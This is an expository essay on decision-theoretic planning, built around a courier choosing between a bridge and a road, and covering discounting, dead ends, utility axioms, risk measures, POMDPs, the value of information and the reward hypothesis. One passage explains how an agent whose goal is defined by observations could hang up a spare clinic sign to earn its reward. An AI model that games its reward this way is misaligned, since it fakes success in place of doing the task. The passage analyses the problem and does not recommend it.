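With these numbers, the road has both the higher probability of success and the higher discounted reward when a failure loses the parcel. But the two criteria can easily disagree. If the chance of losing the parcel were 0.1, the bridge would be worth 0.81 and a courier maximising discounted reward would take it, although the road is certain to deliver. The bridge has the higher discounted reward whenever the chance of failure is below 0.19. Impatience can also make the bridge preferable. With a failure chance of 0.3, the bridge has the higher discounted reward for any γ below about 0.84.

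The route with the fewest expected moves may not have the highest discounted reward, even when delivery is certain. Suppose that each crossing in the retry version failed with probability 0.68. The bridge would take 4.125 moves on average, more than the road, but its discounted reward would be higher, at 0.742. Each further move of delay reduces the reward by less than the one before, so compared with arriving on the fourth move, arriving on the second gains 0.171 and arriving on the sixth loses only 0.139. A courier that maximises discounted reward will therefore sometimes accept a later average arrival for a chance of arriving early.

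Someone with a deadline may want the opposite. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) compares minimising the expected length of a path with maximising the probability of a short path, and recommends the latter for risk-averse agents. If the clinic closes after four moves, the original retry bridge gives the courier three attempts and a 97.3% chance of arriving in time. The road always takes exactly four moves, so it is safer, although slower on average. If the clinic closes after three moves, the road is too slow and the bridge gives the courier a 91% chance of arriving in time.

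### Dead ends

The aims conflict most when an agent may end up in a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, call such a state a dead end. Planners that minimise expected cost usually assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. But sometimes every policy may lead to a dead end, just as every plan for climbing Everest carries a risk of death. If costs keep accumulating in the dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to choose between them.

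Kolobov and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the comparison. One is to assign a finite penalty, D, to failure. In their example, someone has a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A business jet is almost sure to arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection may not. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the cheap flight is the rational choice.

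For the courier, the penalty D for failing can be measured in moves. The bridge then has an expected total of 2 + 0.3D and the road has a total of 4, so the bridge is better than the road if D is below 20/3, or about 6.7 moves. The agent may also give up and accept the penalty D whenever the expected total for continuing is higher than D. (Without this option, a state that still offers a small chance of success could be rated worse than a dead end.) If D is below about 2.9 moves, the courier shouldn't set out.

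The other repair treats failure as infinitely bad. The agent first maximises its probability of success, and considers cost only to choose between policies that tie. Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty D always gives the same optimal policies, and for the courier any D above 20/3 is large enough. They know of no principled way to choose D in advance, but in their experiments on two families of planning problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and solving the problems with it was at least ten times faster than with an infinite penalty.

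The choice of plan also depends on which costs count. The infinite-penalty criterion counts costs only on runs that reach the goal. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a criterion that also counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible. Suppose two routes each deliver with probability 0.7 and take ten moves when they succeed, but failures happen after two moves on one route and after nine on the other. Only the criterion that includes failed runs favours the route that fails early.

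Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal as well as the map. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. Each move left succeeds with probability p_L and each move right with probability p_R; if a move fails, the agent stays where it is. The goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle at the next step, which takes one successful move. A failed move on the way to an end only delays the agent, but a failed move at the end makes the goal unachievable, even though the agent can still move as freely as before. Always moving left therefore succeeds with probability p_L and always moving right with probability p_R, so the better direction is the one with the higher probability.

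### From an ordering to strengths of preference

The courier's trip can end in an early delivery, a late delivery or a lost parcel, in that order of preference. This ordering is no longer enough to decide which route to take. In the lost-parcel version, the road guarantees a late delivery, while the bridge gives a 70% chance of an early delivery and a 30% chance of losing the parcel.

If an early delivery is worth 1 and a lost parcel 0, the courier should take the road when a late delivery is worth more than 0.7. Under the courier's reward function, a late delivery is worth 0.729/0.9 = 0.81, so the courier should take the road. Squaring all three values keeps the outcomes in the same order but lowers the value of a late delivery to about 0.66, so the courier should then take the bridge.

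If there are only two possible outcomes, an ordering is still enough, because the agent can maximise the probability of the better one. This can lead to absurd behaviour when the two outcomes leave out other things the agent cares about. For example, *Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent whose only goal is to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident, and which would therefore never walk down a pavement or even visit the ground floor of a building.

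The strength of a preference is defined by choices between gambles. A value of 0.81 for a late delivery means that the courier would be indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with an 81% chance of an early delivery and a 19% chance of a lost parcel. The numbers therefore don't need to measure pleasure or any other feeling.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a numerical utility. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", ≻ for "better than" and ∼ for "equally good". Let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The conditions, or axioms, are:

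- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p for which B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Doubling every utility or adding 5 to each never changes the agent's choices, but squaring them can, as it did for the courier.

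The proof is short when there is a best and a worst outcome. By continuity, every outcome is as good as some gamble between those two. For each outcome, let u be the probability of the best outcome in its equivalent gamble. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome of any gamble with its equivalent gamble without making the whole better or worse. This leaves a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best is the expected value of u. The agent prefers a higher probability of the best outcome, so it prefers a higher expected u.

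For a planning agent, the outcomes are whole histories, so the theorem justifies comparing policies by expected utility. Treating the utility of a history as a sum of discounted rewards requires further assumptions.

Agents that treat failure as infinitely bad violate continuity. A courier that ranks the probability of delivery above everything else prefers a certain late delivery to any gamble that might lose the parcel, however small the chance, so no single utility number can describe how it values late delivery. Defenders of continuity point out that people routinely accept tiny risks of death for minor conveniences, as when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

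### The dispute over independence

Independence is the most controversial axiom. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate it. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

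No utility function fits both answers. In the first choice, both options include an 89% chance of a million. After subtracting that, choosing the certain million means that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0). The second answer means that it is smaller. The two choices differ only in what the shared 89% pays, which is a million in the first and nothing in the second. By independence, a part that both options share shouldn't affect which one the agent prefers.

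People who give these answers may reply that the shared part does matter, because ending up with nothing feels worse if you turned down a certain million. A defender of independence can accept this and count "nothing, after turning down a million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. But if we can define a new outcome whenever a choice seems to violate the axiom, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

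A stronger defence of independence comes from dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start unless it learns something the plan didn't allow for. Suppose a draw settles 89% of cases immediately, and in the other 11% the agent chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it would take the certain million at that point, it abandons its plan in the version where the 89% pays nothing, because before that draw it preferred the chance of $5 million. If it would take the 10/11 chance, it abandons its plan in the version where the 89% pays $1 million, because before that draw it preferred the certain million. An agent that satisfies independence never abandons its plan in this way.

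This argument assumes that, after the draw, the agent ignores what would have happened if the draw had gone differently. Someone who rejects independence can reject that assumption too. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its original plan because it was the plan. An agent can also foresee that it will change its mind and choose its first steps with that in mind, for example by paying to remove the later option. So dynamic consistency doesn't prove that violating independence is irrational. But an agent that violates it has to break some of its plans, restrict its later options, or let its choices depend on events that are no longer possible, and each makes planning harder.

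### Attitudes to risk and step-by-step planning

Disliking risk doesn't by itself violate any of the axioms. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50. The expected values are equal, but most people prefer the certain 50. A concave utility function, which rises less steeply as the amount grows, produces this preference. With u(x) = √x, the gamble is only as good as a certain 2.5, which economists call its certainty equivalent.

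Expected discounted reward is neutral about risk in the total reward, G. One popular way to change that, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, is to maximise

−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λG)]

where λ is positive for a risk-averse agent. For small λ this is roughly the mean of G minus λ/2 times its variance. Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases.

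Suppose the town repairs the bridge so that a crossing loses the parcel only one time in ten. A risk-neutral courier takes the bridge, which is worth 0.81 against 0.729 for the road. Under the exponential criterion with λ = 1, the bridge is worth 0.764, so the courier still takes it. With λ = 2 it is worth 0.696, and the courier takes the road. (The approximation by mean and variance gives 0.737, which would wrongly favor the bridge.) Under CVaR with α = 0.5, the worst half of bridge trips consists of the 10% that fail and another 40% that succeed, for an average of 0.72, so the courier narrowly prefers the road.

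But CVaR can make an agent change its mind partway through. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether the courier has to drive, and the courier gets the full reward of 1 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the worst half of all cases is the half in which it has to drive. Those cases average 0.81 with the bridge and 0.729 with the road, so the courier plans to take the bridge. Once the courier knows it has to drive, the worst half of the remaining cases averages 0.72 with the bridge, and it takes the road. This is the same kind of reversal as in Allais's example, because mixing each route with the same chance of the same prize changes which route is better.

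The reversal also breaks the Bellman equation, which is used to work backwards, choosing the best action in each state without considering other branches. For undiscounted rewards and a fixed number of steps, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can optimise a measure of total reward exactly in this way only if the measure has two properties. The first is an independence property much like the axiom. The second is that adding the same amount to two gambles never reverses their order, because otherwise the best action could depend on what the agent has already earned. Among continuous measures, only the mean and the exponential criterion, or measures that rank gambles the same way, have both.

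The exponential criterion passes because e^(−λ(x + G)) equals e^(−λx) × e^(−λG). The agent's earnings so far, x, become a common factor and drop out of the comparison. A courier with a thousand successful deliveries therefore has to be exactly as cautious about the next one as a beginner. Discounting also complicates the criterion, because later rewards shrink and the λ that applies to them has to change at each step. The best policy then depends on the time as well as the state.

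Agents that want some other attitude to risk can add information to the state. If the state records the total reward so far, step-by-step planning works again for CVaR, but the total can take a continuous range of values, which makes the problem much larger. Recording the current risk level instead takes less computation. In the coin example, the worst half of all cases consists of all the cases in which the courier has to drive, so the correct risk level at the depot is 1, and the courier should still take the bridge.

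In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) identified an error in this less computationally demanding method. Many papers had used it, and some had claimed it was optimal. The method correctly evaluates a given policy under CVaR, but it can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. The right risk levels depend on the policy, but the method chooses the best action separately for each possible risk level. It can therefore calculate a value that no single policy achieves. They note that the error also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

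Another solution is to apply the risk measure at every step, to the values of the next states. Osogami (2012) proposes this in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, after showing that a simple modification of discounted expected utility leads to inconsistent choices over time. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work had shown that only risk measures built this way are time-consistent. In the coin example, the courier first works out that the depot is worth 0.729 if it takes the road, and then applies CVaR to the coin toss. It plans to take the road and does so. But by the original standard, the worst half of all cases, this plan is worth 0.729, while another available plan is worth 0.81.

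## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole situation?

Until now, the courier has always known which state it was in. Suppose instead that the bridge is either open or closed all day, and the courier can't see which from the depot. It assigns probability p to the bridge being open. The courier always reaches the clinic if it takes an open bridge, but it loses the parcel if it enters a closed one. The road is still safe and slow. The courier can now also phone the bridge keeper, which takes one move and reveals whether the bridge is open.

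At p = 0.7, taking the bridge is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the same as when each crossing had a three-in-ten chance of losing the parcel. The phone call is useful here because a closed bridge is already closed when the courier sets out, whereas nobody can find out in advance whether a gust of wind will spoil a crossing.

### Belief states

The courier now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Each state specifies where the courier is and whether the bridge is open. The courier observes only its own position, so it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state. At the depot, the single number p is enough to describe b.

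The agent updates its belief state after every action and observation. Let P(o|s′,a) be the chance of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive the new belief from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o|s′,a) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

The sum over the states s that the agent may have been in gives the probability of s′ before the agent accounts for the observation. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to states in which o is likely. Dividing by P(o|b,a), the overall chance of observing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

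For example, suppose a passing driver tells the courier that the bridge is open, and drivers are right 80% of the time whether it is open or closed. With p = 0.7, the chance that the bridge is open and the driver says so is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The chance that it is closed and the driver says "open" is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. So p rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. If the driver had said "closed", p would have fallen to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37.

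An agent can also learn from not seeing its goal. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times out of ten and otherwise takes it west. A move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. If it still doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares change from 1/3 each to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, it is 74% sure that it is in the last square.

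Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning the agent could learn nothing more about the current state from its history. The most likely state alone is not sufficient. At p = 0.7, a courier that assumed the most likely state would take the bridge, the worst of its three options.

### Planning over beliefs

Since the belief state contains everything useful from the past, it has the Markov property. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions are the same as before, and the reward for an action is its average over the states the agent may be in, r(b,a) = Σ b(s) r(s,a). The next belief depends on what the agent happens to observe, so the Bellman optimality equation becomes

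V*(b) = max over a of [ r(b,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V*(b′) ]

where the sum runs over observations and b′ is the updated belief after each one.

The courier learns from the phone call whether the bridge is open, which it is with probability p. The depot is then worth 0.9 if the bridge is open and 0.729 if it is closed. Since the call takes a move, its value is 0.9 × (0.9p + 0.729(1 − p)) = 0.6561 + 0.1539p.

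| First action | Value | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0.9p | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.855 |
| Take the road | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Call | 0.6561 + 0.1539p | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.802 |

The road is best when p is below about 0.474, the call is best from there up to about 0.879, and the bridge is best above that. Plotted against p, each action's value is a straight line, and the optimal value is the highest line at each point. As p increases, the optimal value is flat at first, then rises gently, then steeply.

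Every POMDP with a finite horizon, meaning a fixed number of remaining steps, has an optimal value function of this shape. Smallwood and Sondik studied such problems in 1973, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain the shape using policy trees. A policy tree gives a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, until the steps run out. If the agent follows a given tree from a known state s, its expected total reward is V_tree(s). If it only has a belief b, it can expect the average, Σ b(s) V_tree(s), which is linear in b. The optimal value at each b is the largest of these linear functions, so it is piecewise linear. It is also convex, which means that it never bends downwards.

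The courier has six policy trees that include at most one call: take the bridge, take the road, or call and then choose a route for each of the two answers. Only three of them are ever optimal. For example, calling and then taking the road, regardless of the answer, is worth 0.6561, which is always less than the value of taking the road immediately.

Most problems have far more trees. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees of two steps, 128 of three and 32,768 of four. Before adding each step, an algorithm can discard every tree that is nowhere better than the rest. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids generating most of these useless trees. For each first action, it starts with one tree and uses linear programming to look for a belief, called a witness, at which a tree it doesn't yet have would do better. It adds the best tree for that belief and stops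 when there are no more witnesses. This is often much faster, but Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) that the value function itself can have exponentially many pieces.

### When it is worth finding out

If the call took no time, the courier could expect 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.729 = 0.849 at p = 0.7. Without information, it can expect at most 0.729. The difference of 0.120 is the value of the information. The call delays delivery by one move, which reduces the 0.849 by a tenth, or 0.085, so the courier gains 0.035 by calling.

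For a courier with p between 0.474 and 0.879, finding out about the bridge has therefore become a subgoal. Its terminal goal hasn't changed, and the call doesn't bring it any closer to the clinic. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that almost every action both changes the world and provides information. For example, stopping to ask the way delays a robot, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

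Free information never lowers the expected value for an agent that plans this way. The driver's report moves p to 0.90 with probability 0.62 and to 0.37 with probability 0.38, which average to the original 0.7. Because the value function is convex, the average of its values at the two new beliefs is at least its value at the old one. Here the expected value rises from 0.764 to 0.781, because the courier no longer needs to call. The courier takes the bridge if the driver says "open" and the road otherwise. If the courier had to wait a move for the report, the value would fall to 0.703, and taking the road immediately would be better.

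Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. If there were no road, the call would be useless, because the courier could do nothing with the news that the bridge was closed. If the call took two moves, calling and then crossing would take four moves, which is no faster than taking the road.

The value of information also depends on the goal. If only the undiscounted chance of delivery counts, the courier may call first but has no reason to, because the road already delivers with certainty and so does calling first. If the road lost one parcel in ten, calling would help. At p = 0.7, calling first would deliver with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, compared with 0.9 for taking the road. A courier that minimises its expected number of moves has a reason to call even if the road never loses a parcel, because at p = 0.7 calling first takes 3.6 moves on average, while the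 road takes 4.

All of these calculations depend on p, and the courier may have the wrong value for it. If the bridges in this town are open only 30% of the time, a courier that believes p is 0.7 calls and earns 0.702 on average, slightly less than the road would give it. A courier that believes p is 0.95 takes the bridge without calling and earns 0.27 on average. Calling therefore also limits the loss from a wrong estimate of p.

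An agent may have no basis for choosing a value of p. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies models with several possible environments and no probabilities for them, where the agent maximises its reward in the worst one. The courier's worst case is a closed bridge, where trying the bridge earns 0, calling earns 0.656 and taking the road earns 0.729. By this standard, the courier should take the road without calling.

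### Goals about the world and goals about observations

When an agent sees everything, a goal about the state is equivalent to a goal about what the agent sees. In a POMDP, the two can differ. For example, "eventually at the clinic" is a condition on the hidden history of states, while "eventually see the clinic's sign" is a condition on the history of observations.

Cifuentes points out that an agent can reach a goal about hidden states without knowing that it has done so. In thick fog, the courier might leave the parcel at an unmarked door that happens to be the clinic's. The courier has then met the goal but may keep looking for the clinic all day.

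McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, build a whole framework on this possibility. In their models, success is an event that the agent may never observe, and the agent maximises the probability that success happens at least once. This affects how it should plan. Suppose the courier has two copies of a letter and two unmarked doors in front of it, and is 70% sure that the clinic is on the left. It leaves one copy at the left door. It should now take the other copy to the right door, just as it would if it knew that the first delivery had failed. If the first delivery succeeded, nothing the courier does now matters, so only the cases in which it failed are relevant to the decision. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating value-laden filtering. (It also makes beliefs harder to tell from goals in observed behaviour, because someone watching might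 conclude that the courier thinks the left door was wrong.)

A goal about observations has the opposite weakness: an agent can satisfy it by changing what it sees. Suppose the courier gets its reward of 1 for seeing the clinic's sign, and it can hang up a spare sign at the depot in one move. Hanging up the sign is worth 1, more than any way of getting to the clinic. The courier is correctly pursuing its goal, because the goal is a set of observation histories that includes "depot, then sign", and hanging up the spare sign is the quickest way to produce a history in that set.

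Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the belief MDP avoids this problem if the agent's model is correct. The reward r(b,a) is calculated from beliefs, but beliefs from a correct model match the real probabilities, so the expected reward is real as well. The agent can't earn more by convincing itself that it is in a good state. A courier that hangs up the spare sign knows that it will now see a sign whether or not it is at the clinic. P(o|s′,a) is then the same for both possibilities, so the sign doesn't change its belief. But if the courier's model doesn't include spare signs, and someone else puts one up outside a bakery, the courier will be wrongly confident that it has reached the clinic.

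If an agent has to stop and report when it has finished, neither form of goal may be quite right. One solution is to require both, so that the courier must be at the clinic and also be, say, 95% sure of it. A courier in the fog then has a reason to knock and ask.

### Knowing what to do next

A courier at the depot can't carry out the plan "If the bridge is open, take it; otherwise take the road", because it doesn't know whether the bridge is open. At p = 0.7, the plan would be worth 0.849 to a courier who could see the bridge, more than anything else that courier could do.

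Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, argued that incomplete knowledge gives a planning agent two extra tasks. Besides checking its plan's physical requirements, the agent must check that it has all the information needed to carry out the plan. It must also be able to work out how to get information it lacks. Moore's theory therefore covers both the knowledge an action requires and the action's effect on what the agent knows. For example, the courier has to know the keeper's number to make the phone call, and the call gives the courier information about the bridge.

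Son and Baral (2001) give an example with a door that may be locked. The plan "if the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and push it" would open the door in either case, but an agent that doesn't know whether the door is locked can't follow it. Adding the action "check if locked" at the beginning turns it into a plan that always works.

*What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996) defines a plan as a program in a simple robot language, which may contain branches and loops. A plan is correct if the robot knows at the outset that running it will lead to the goal. "Call, then take the bridge if it is open and the road if it isn't" is correct by this standard. So is calling and then taking the road whatever the answer, although the call is redundant. Taking the bridge without calling isn't correct at any p below 1.

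Levesque's test is stricter than maximising expected reward. Under the Bellman equation, the courier should take the bridge at p = 0.95, although it doesn't know that this will get it to the clinic. In many settings no plan would pass the test, because the agent's sensors and movements are never perfectly reliable. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) extends Levesque's definition to noisy acting and sensing.

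Levesque restricts plans to a simple language because working out how to run an arbitrary program might be as hard as planning. "Do whatever gets the parcel to the clinic fastest" correctly describes what the courier should do, but the courier would still have to work out what that is. *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* drops the restriction and instead requires a plan to be epistemically feasible, meaning that at every stage the agent must know what step to take next from what it knew at the start and what it has sensed since.

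A POMDP builds in a version of this requirement. A policy depends only on the agent's actions and observations so far, so it gives the same action, or the same probabilities of actions, in any two situations with the same observable history. The instruction "if the bridge is open, take it" violates this condition at the depot, so it isn't a policy in the courier's POMDP.

### Memory and random choices

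Even a policy of this form is useless to an agent that can't remember the history. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that an agent can condition its actions only on what it remembers and what it observes now. The belief state reduces how much the agent has to remember. The courier doesn't need to record what was said in the phone call or when it happened, only the resulting p. An agent that follows a policy tree doesn't even need to update its beliefs, because its position in the tree reflects everything it has seen.

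The simplest possible agent has no memory and reacts only to its latest observation. Unless it chooses at random, it has to take the same action in every state that looks the same, which can leave it stuck. Cifuentes gives an example with three states and two actions. The first two states look identical, and the third is the goal. To get from the first state to the third, the agent has to take one action in the first state and the other in the second. A memoryless agent that always chooses the same action never reaches the goal, but one that picks between the two at random at every step reaches it with probability 1.

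Random choice is only a substitute for memory in this example. An agent that knows it starts in the first state and can remember whether it has moved yet can take the right action each time and arrive in two steps. (Random policies also matter for Cifuentes's theorem about world models, because under partial observability a memoryless, deterministic policy may have no chance of reaching a goal.)

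Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) made this problem famous with the example of the absent-minded driver. Before setting out, a driver plans the trip home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and a driver who passes both spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first.

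If the driver always does the same thing at every exit, the best choice is to drive on and earn 1. If the driver instead continues with probability q at each exit, deciding independently each time, the expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q². Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25, and the best probability, 2/3, gives 4/3. A driver who could remember a single fact, such as having passed an exit, would earn 4.

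Tossing one coin in the bar and sticking to the result doesn't help, because that merely averages the payoffs of always exiting and never exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a proof by Isbell from 1957 that random choices can beat every deterministic strategy only if the agent is absent-minded, which means that it can't distinguish two points on the same path. Ordinary forgetfulness, such as forgetting which of two roads it came by, isn't enough. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members receive the same simple instructions. A courier company has the driver's problem if it issues one rule for every exit and its drivers can't tell the exits apart.

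An agent with full memory never needs to randomise to maximise expected reward, because mixing deterministic policies only averages their expected rewards, and at least one of the policies does as well as that average. An agent that plans for the worst case may still need to randomise. If exactly one of two bridges is open and the courier has no other route, any fixed choice earns 0 in the worst case, while tossing a coin earns 0.45 on average whichever bridge is open.

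The absent-minded driver also raises the question of whether a good plan remains justified when the agent carries it out. Suppose the driver decides in the bar to continue at every exit, then reaches one. Since the driver passes both exits under this plan, the chance that this is the first is 1/2. Exiting would then be worth an average of 2, twice as much as the plan. The driver has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before, but now prefers to exit. Yet a driver who would exit at any exit never gets past the first, so this must be the first exit, where exiting is a disaster.

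The same conflict arises with the best random plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. A driver following this plan who reaches an exit should be 60% sure that it is the first. If the driver recalculates the best probability of continuing using that belief, it comes out as 1/3. The driver would stick to the plan made in the bar only if certain of being at the first exit, a belief Piccione and Rubinstein call unreasonable.

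This recalculation assumes that the driver can choose a new rule for both exits at once. If the driver instead controls only the present choice and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and exiting is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. The driver has a 60% chance of being at the first exit, so both options are worth 1.6 on average and there is no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best plan always passes this test, which treats the decision maker as a collection of separate selves. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to them, goes further, arguing that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but never conflict. Treating only the present choice as open seems more accurate, since a driver at one exit cannot act at the other.

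### How hard it is to justify a plan

In an MDP, anyone can confirm that a policy is optimal by checking a list of values, one for each state. The same check works for the courier with an unseen bridge, because its belief about the bridge is only ever p, 0 or 1. In general, the number of possible beliefs is infinite, and finding or checking the best plan is much harder.

When the number of steps is fixed and finite, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether any policy for an MDP earns at least some amount B. For a POMDP, the same question is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take more than polynomial time, and they don't expect every "yes" to have a short proof.

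Bovy and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding a good policy depends on what the agent sees. If it never observes anything, the problem is NP-complete. A good policy may be hard to find, but it is easy to check because it is just a list of actions. The problem is also NP-complete if the agent sees the exact state with some fixed probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing. Each sighting removes the agent's uncertainty, so a policy only has to specify an action for each combination of last-seen state, time of that sighting and current time. If the agent can also receive partial clues, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even if the agent has some chance of observing each state exactly. The policy may then have to respond to exponentially many different sequences of clues.

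Restricting the agent to a small memory usually makes the problem NP-complete again. But as the absent-minded driver shows, the best plan for an agent with little memory can be much worse than the best plan overall.

When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the intuition. There are finitely many states but infinitely many probability distributions over them, so an agent may have to search through infinitely many plans before it knows whether a solution exists.

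Approximation doesn't always help. Fijalkow and colleagues explain that no algorithm can estimate the best chance of reaching a target to within 1/3 for every POMDP. Even telling whether that chance is above 2/3 or below 1/3 is undecidable. But the best chance of avoiding a set of bad states forever can be approximated in every POMDP. So can the best discounted reward, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. If no step earns more than 1 and γ is 0.9, the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 in total, and an algorithm could in principle compare all the 66-step policy trees. Whether the discounted value reaches a threshold is still undecidable, since an estimate can't settle the question if the value lies exactly on the threshold.

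Some goals that sound more demanding are easier to plan for. An algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, although this may take exponential time, according to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025). The answer depends only on which states are possible at each point, not on their probabilities, and there are finitely many sets of possible states. But the question is undecidable again if the probability only has to get arbitrarily close to 1.

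These results apply to algorithms that must handle every POMDP, and many particular problems are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues identify a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a target to any precision. Once the agent knows the state in one of these problems, it will always know it afterwards, because each observation shows which possible result occurred. The courier's problem is in this class because the bridge stays open or closed all day.

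We can also show that a plan is within some margin of the best one without searching through all the others. Evaluating the plan gives a lower limit on what is achievable, and solving the MDP in which the agent sees everything gives an upper limit. At p = 0.7, the courier's plan to call earns 0.764, and a courier that could see the bridge would earn 0.849, so no plan can beat calling by more than 0.085. Good planning algorithms for discounted rewards tighten both limits until they almost meet. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the model-checking programs PRISM and Storm compute similar limits for the undiscounted chance of reaching a target, but those limits may never meet.

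For undiscounted goals, showing that a plan is good enough can be much easier than showing that it is the best. If some plan succeeds with a probability above 0.9, a search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one, and anyone can check it by calculating its chance of success. If there is no such plan, the search may go on forever, and the agent will never be able to tell that it should stop.

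## Can every goal be written as a reward?

The goal "be at the clinic" is easy to turn into numbers, and reinforcement learning usually assumes that every goal can be treated this way. Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, according to which whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference ordering on probability distributions over histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, it always prefers the histories the first policy has produced so far to those the second has produced. The hypothesis is then that, for every such ordering, some reward and discount rank all policies the same way.

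If the ordering satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward is easy to define. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on the whole history up to that point, while an MDP needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

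### A condition on time

For a Markov reward to exist, the ordering must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference between them to change by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

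At the depot, with every move certain, taking the bridge is worth 0.171 more than taking the road. If the courier first waits for one move, the bridge is worth 0.81 and the road 0.6561, so the difference falls to 0.1539, which is 0.9 × 0.171.

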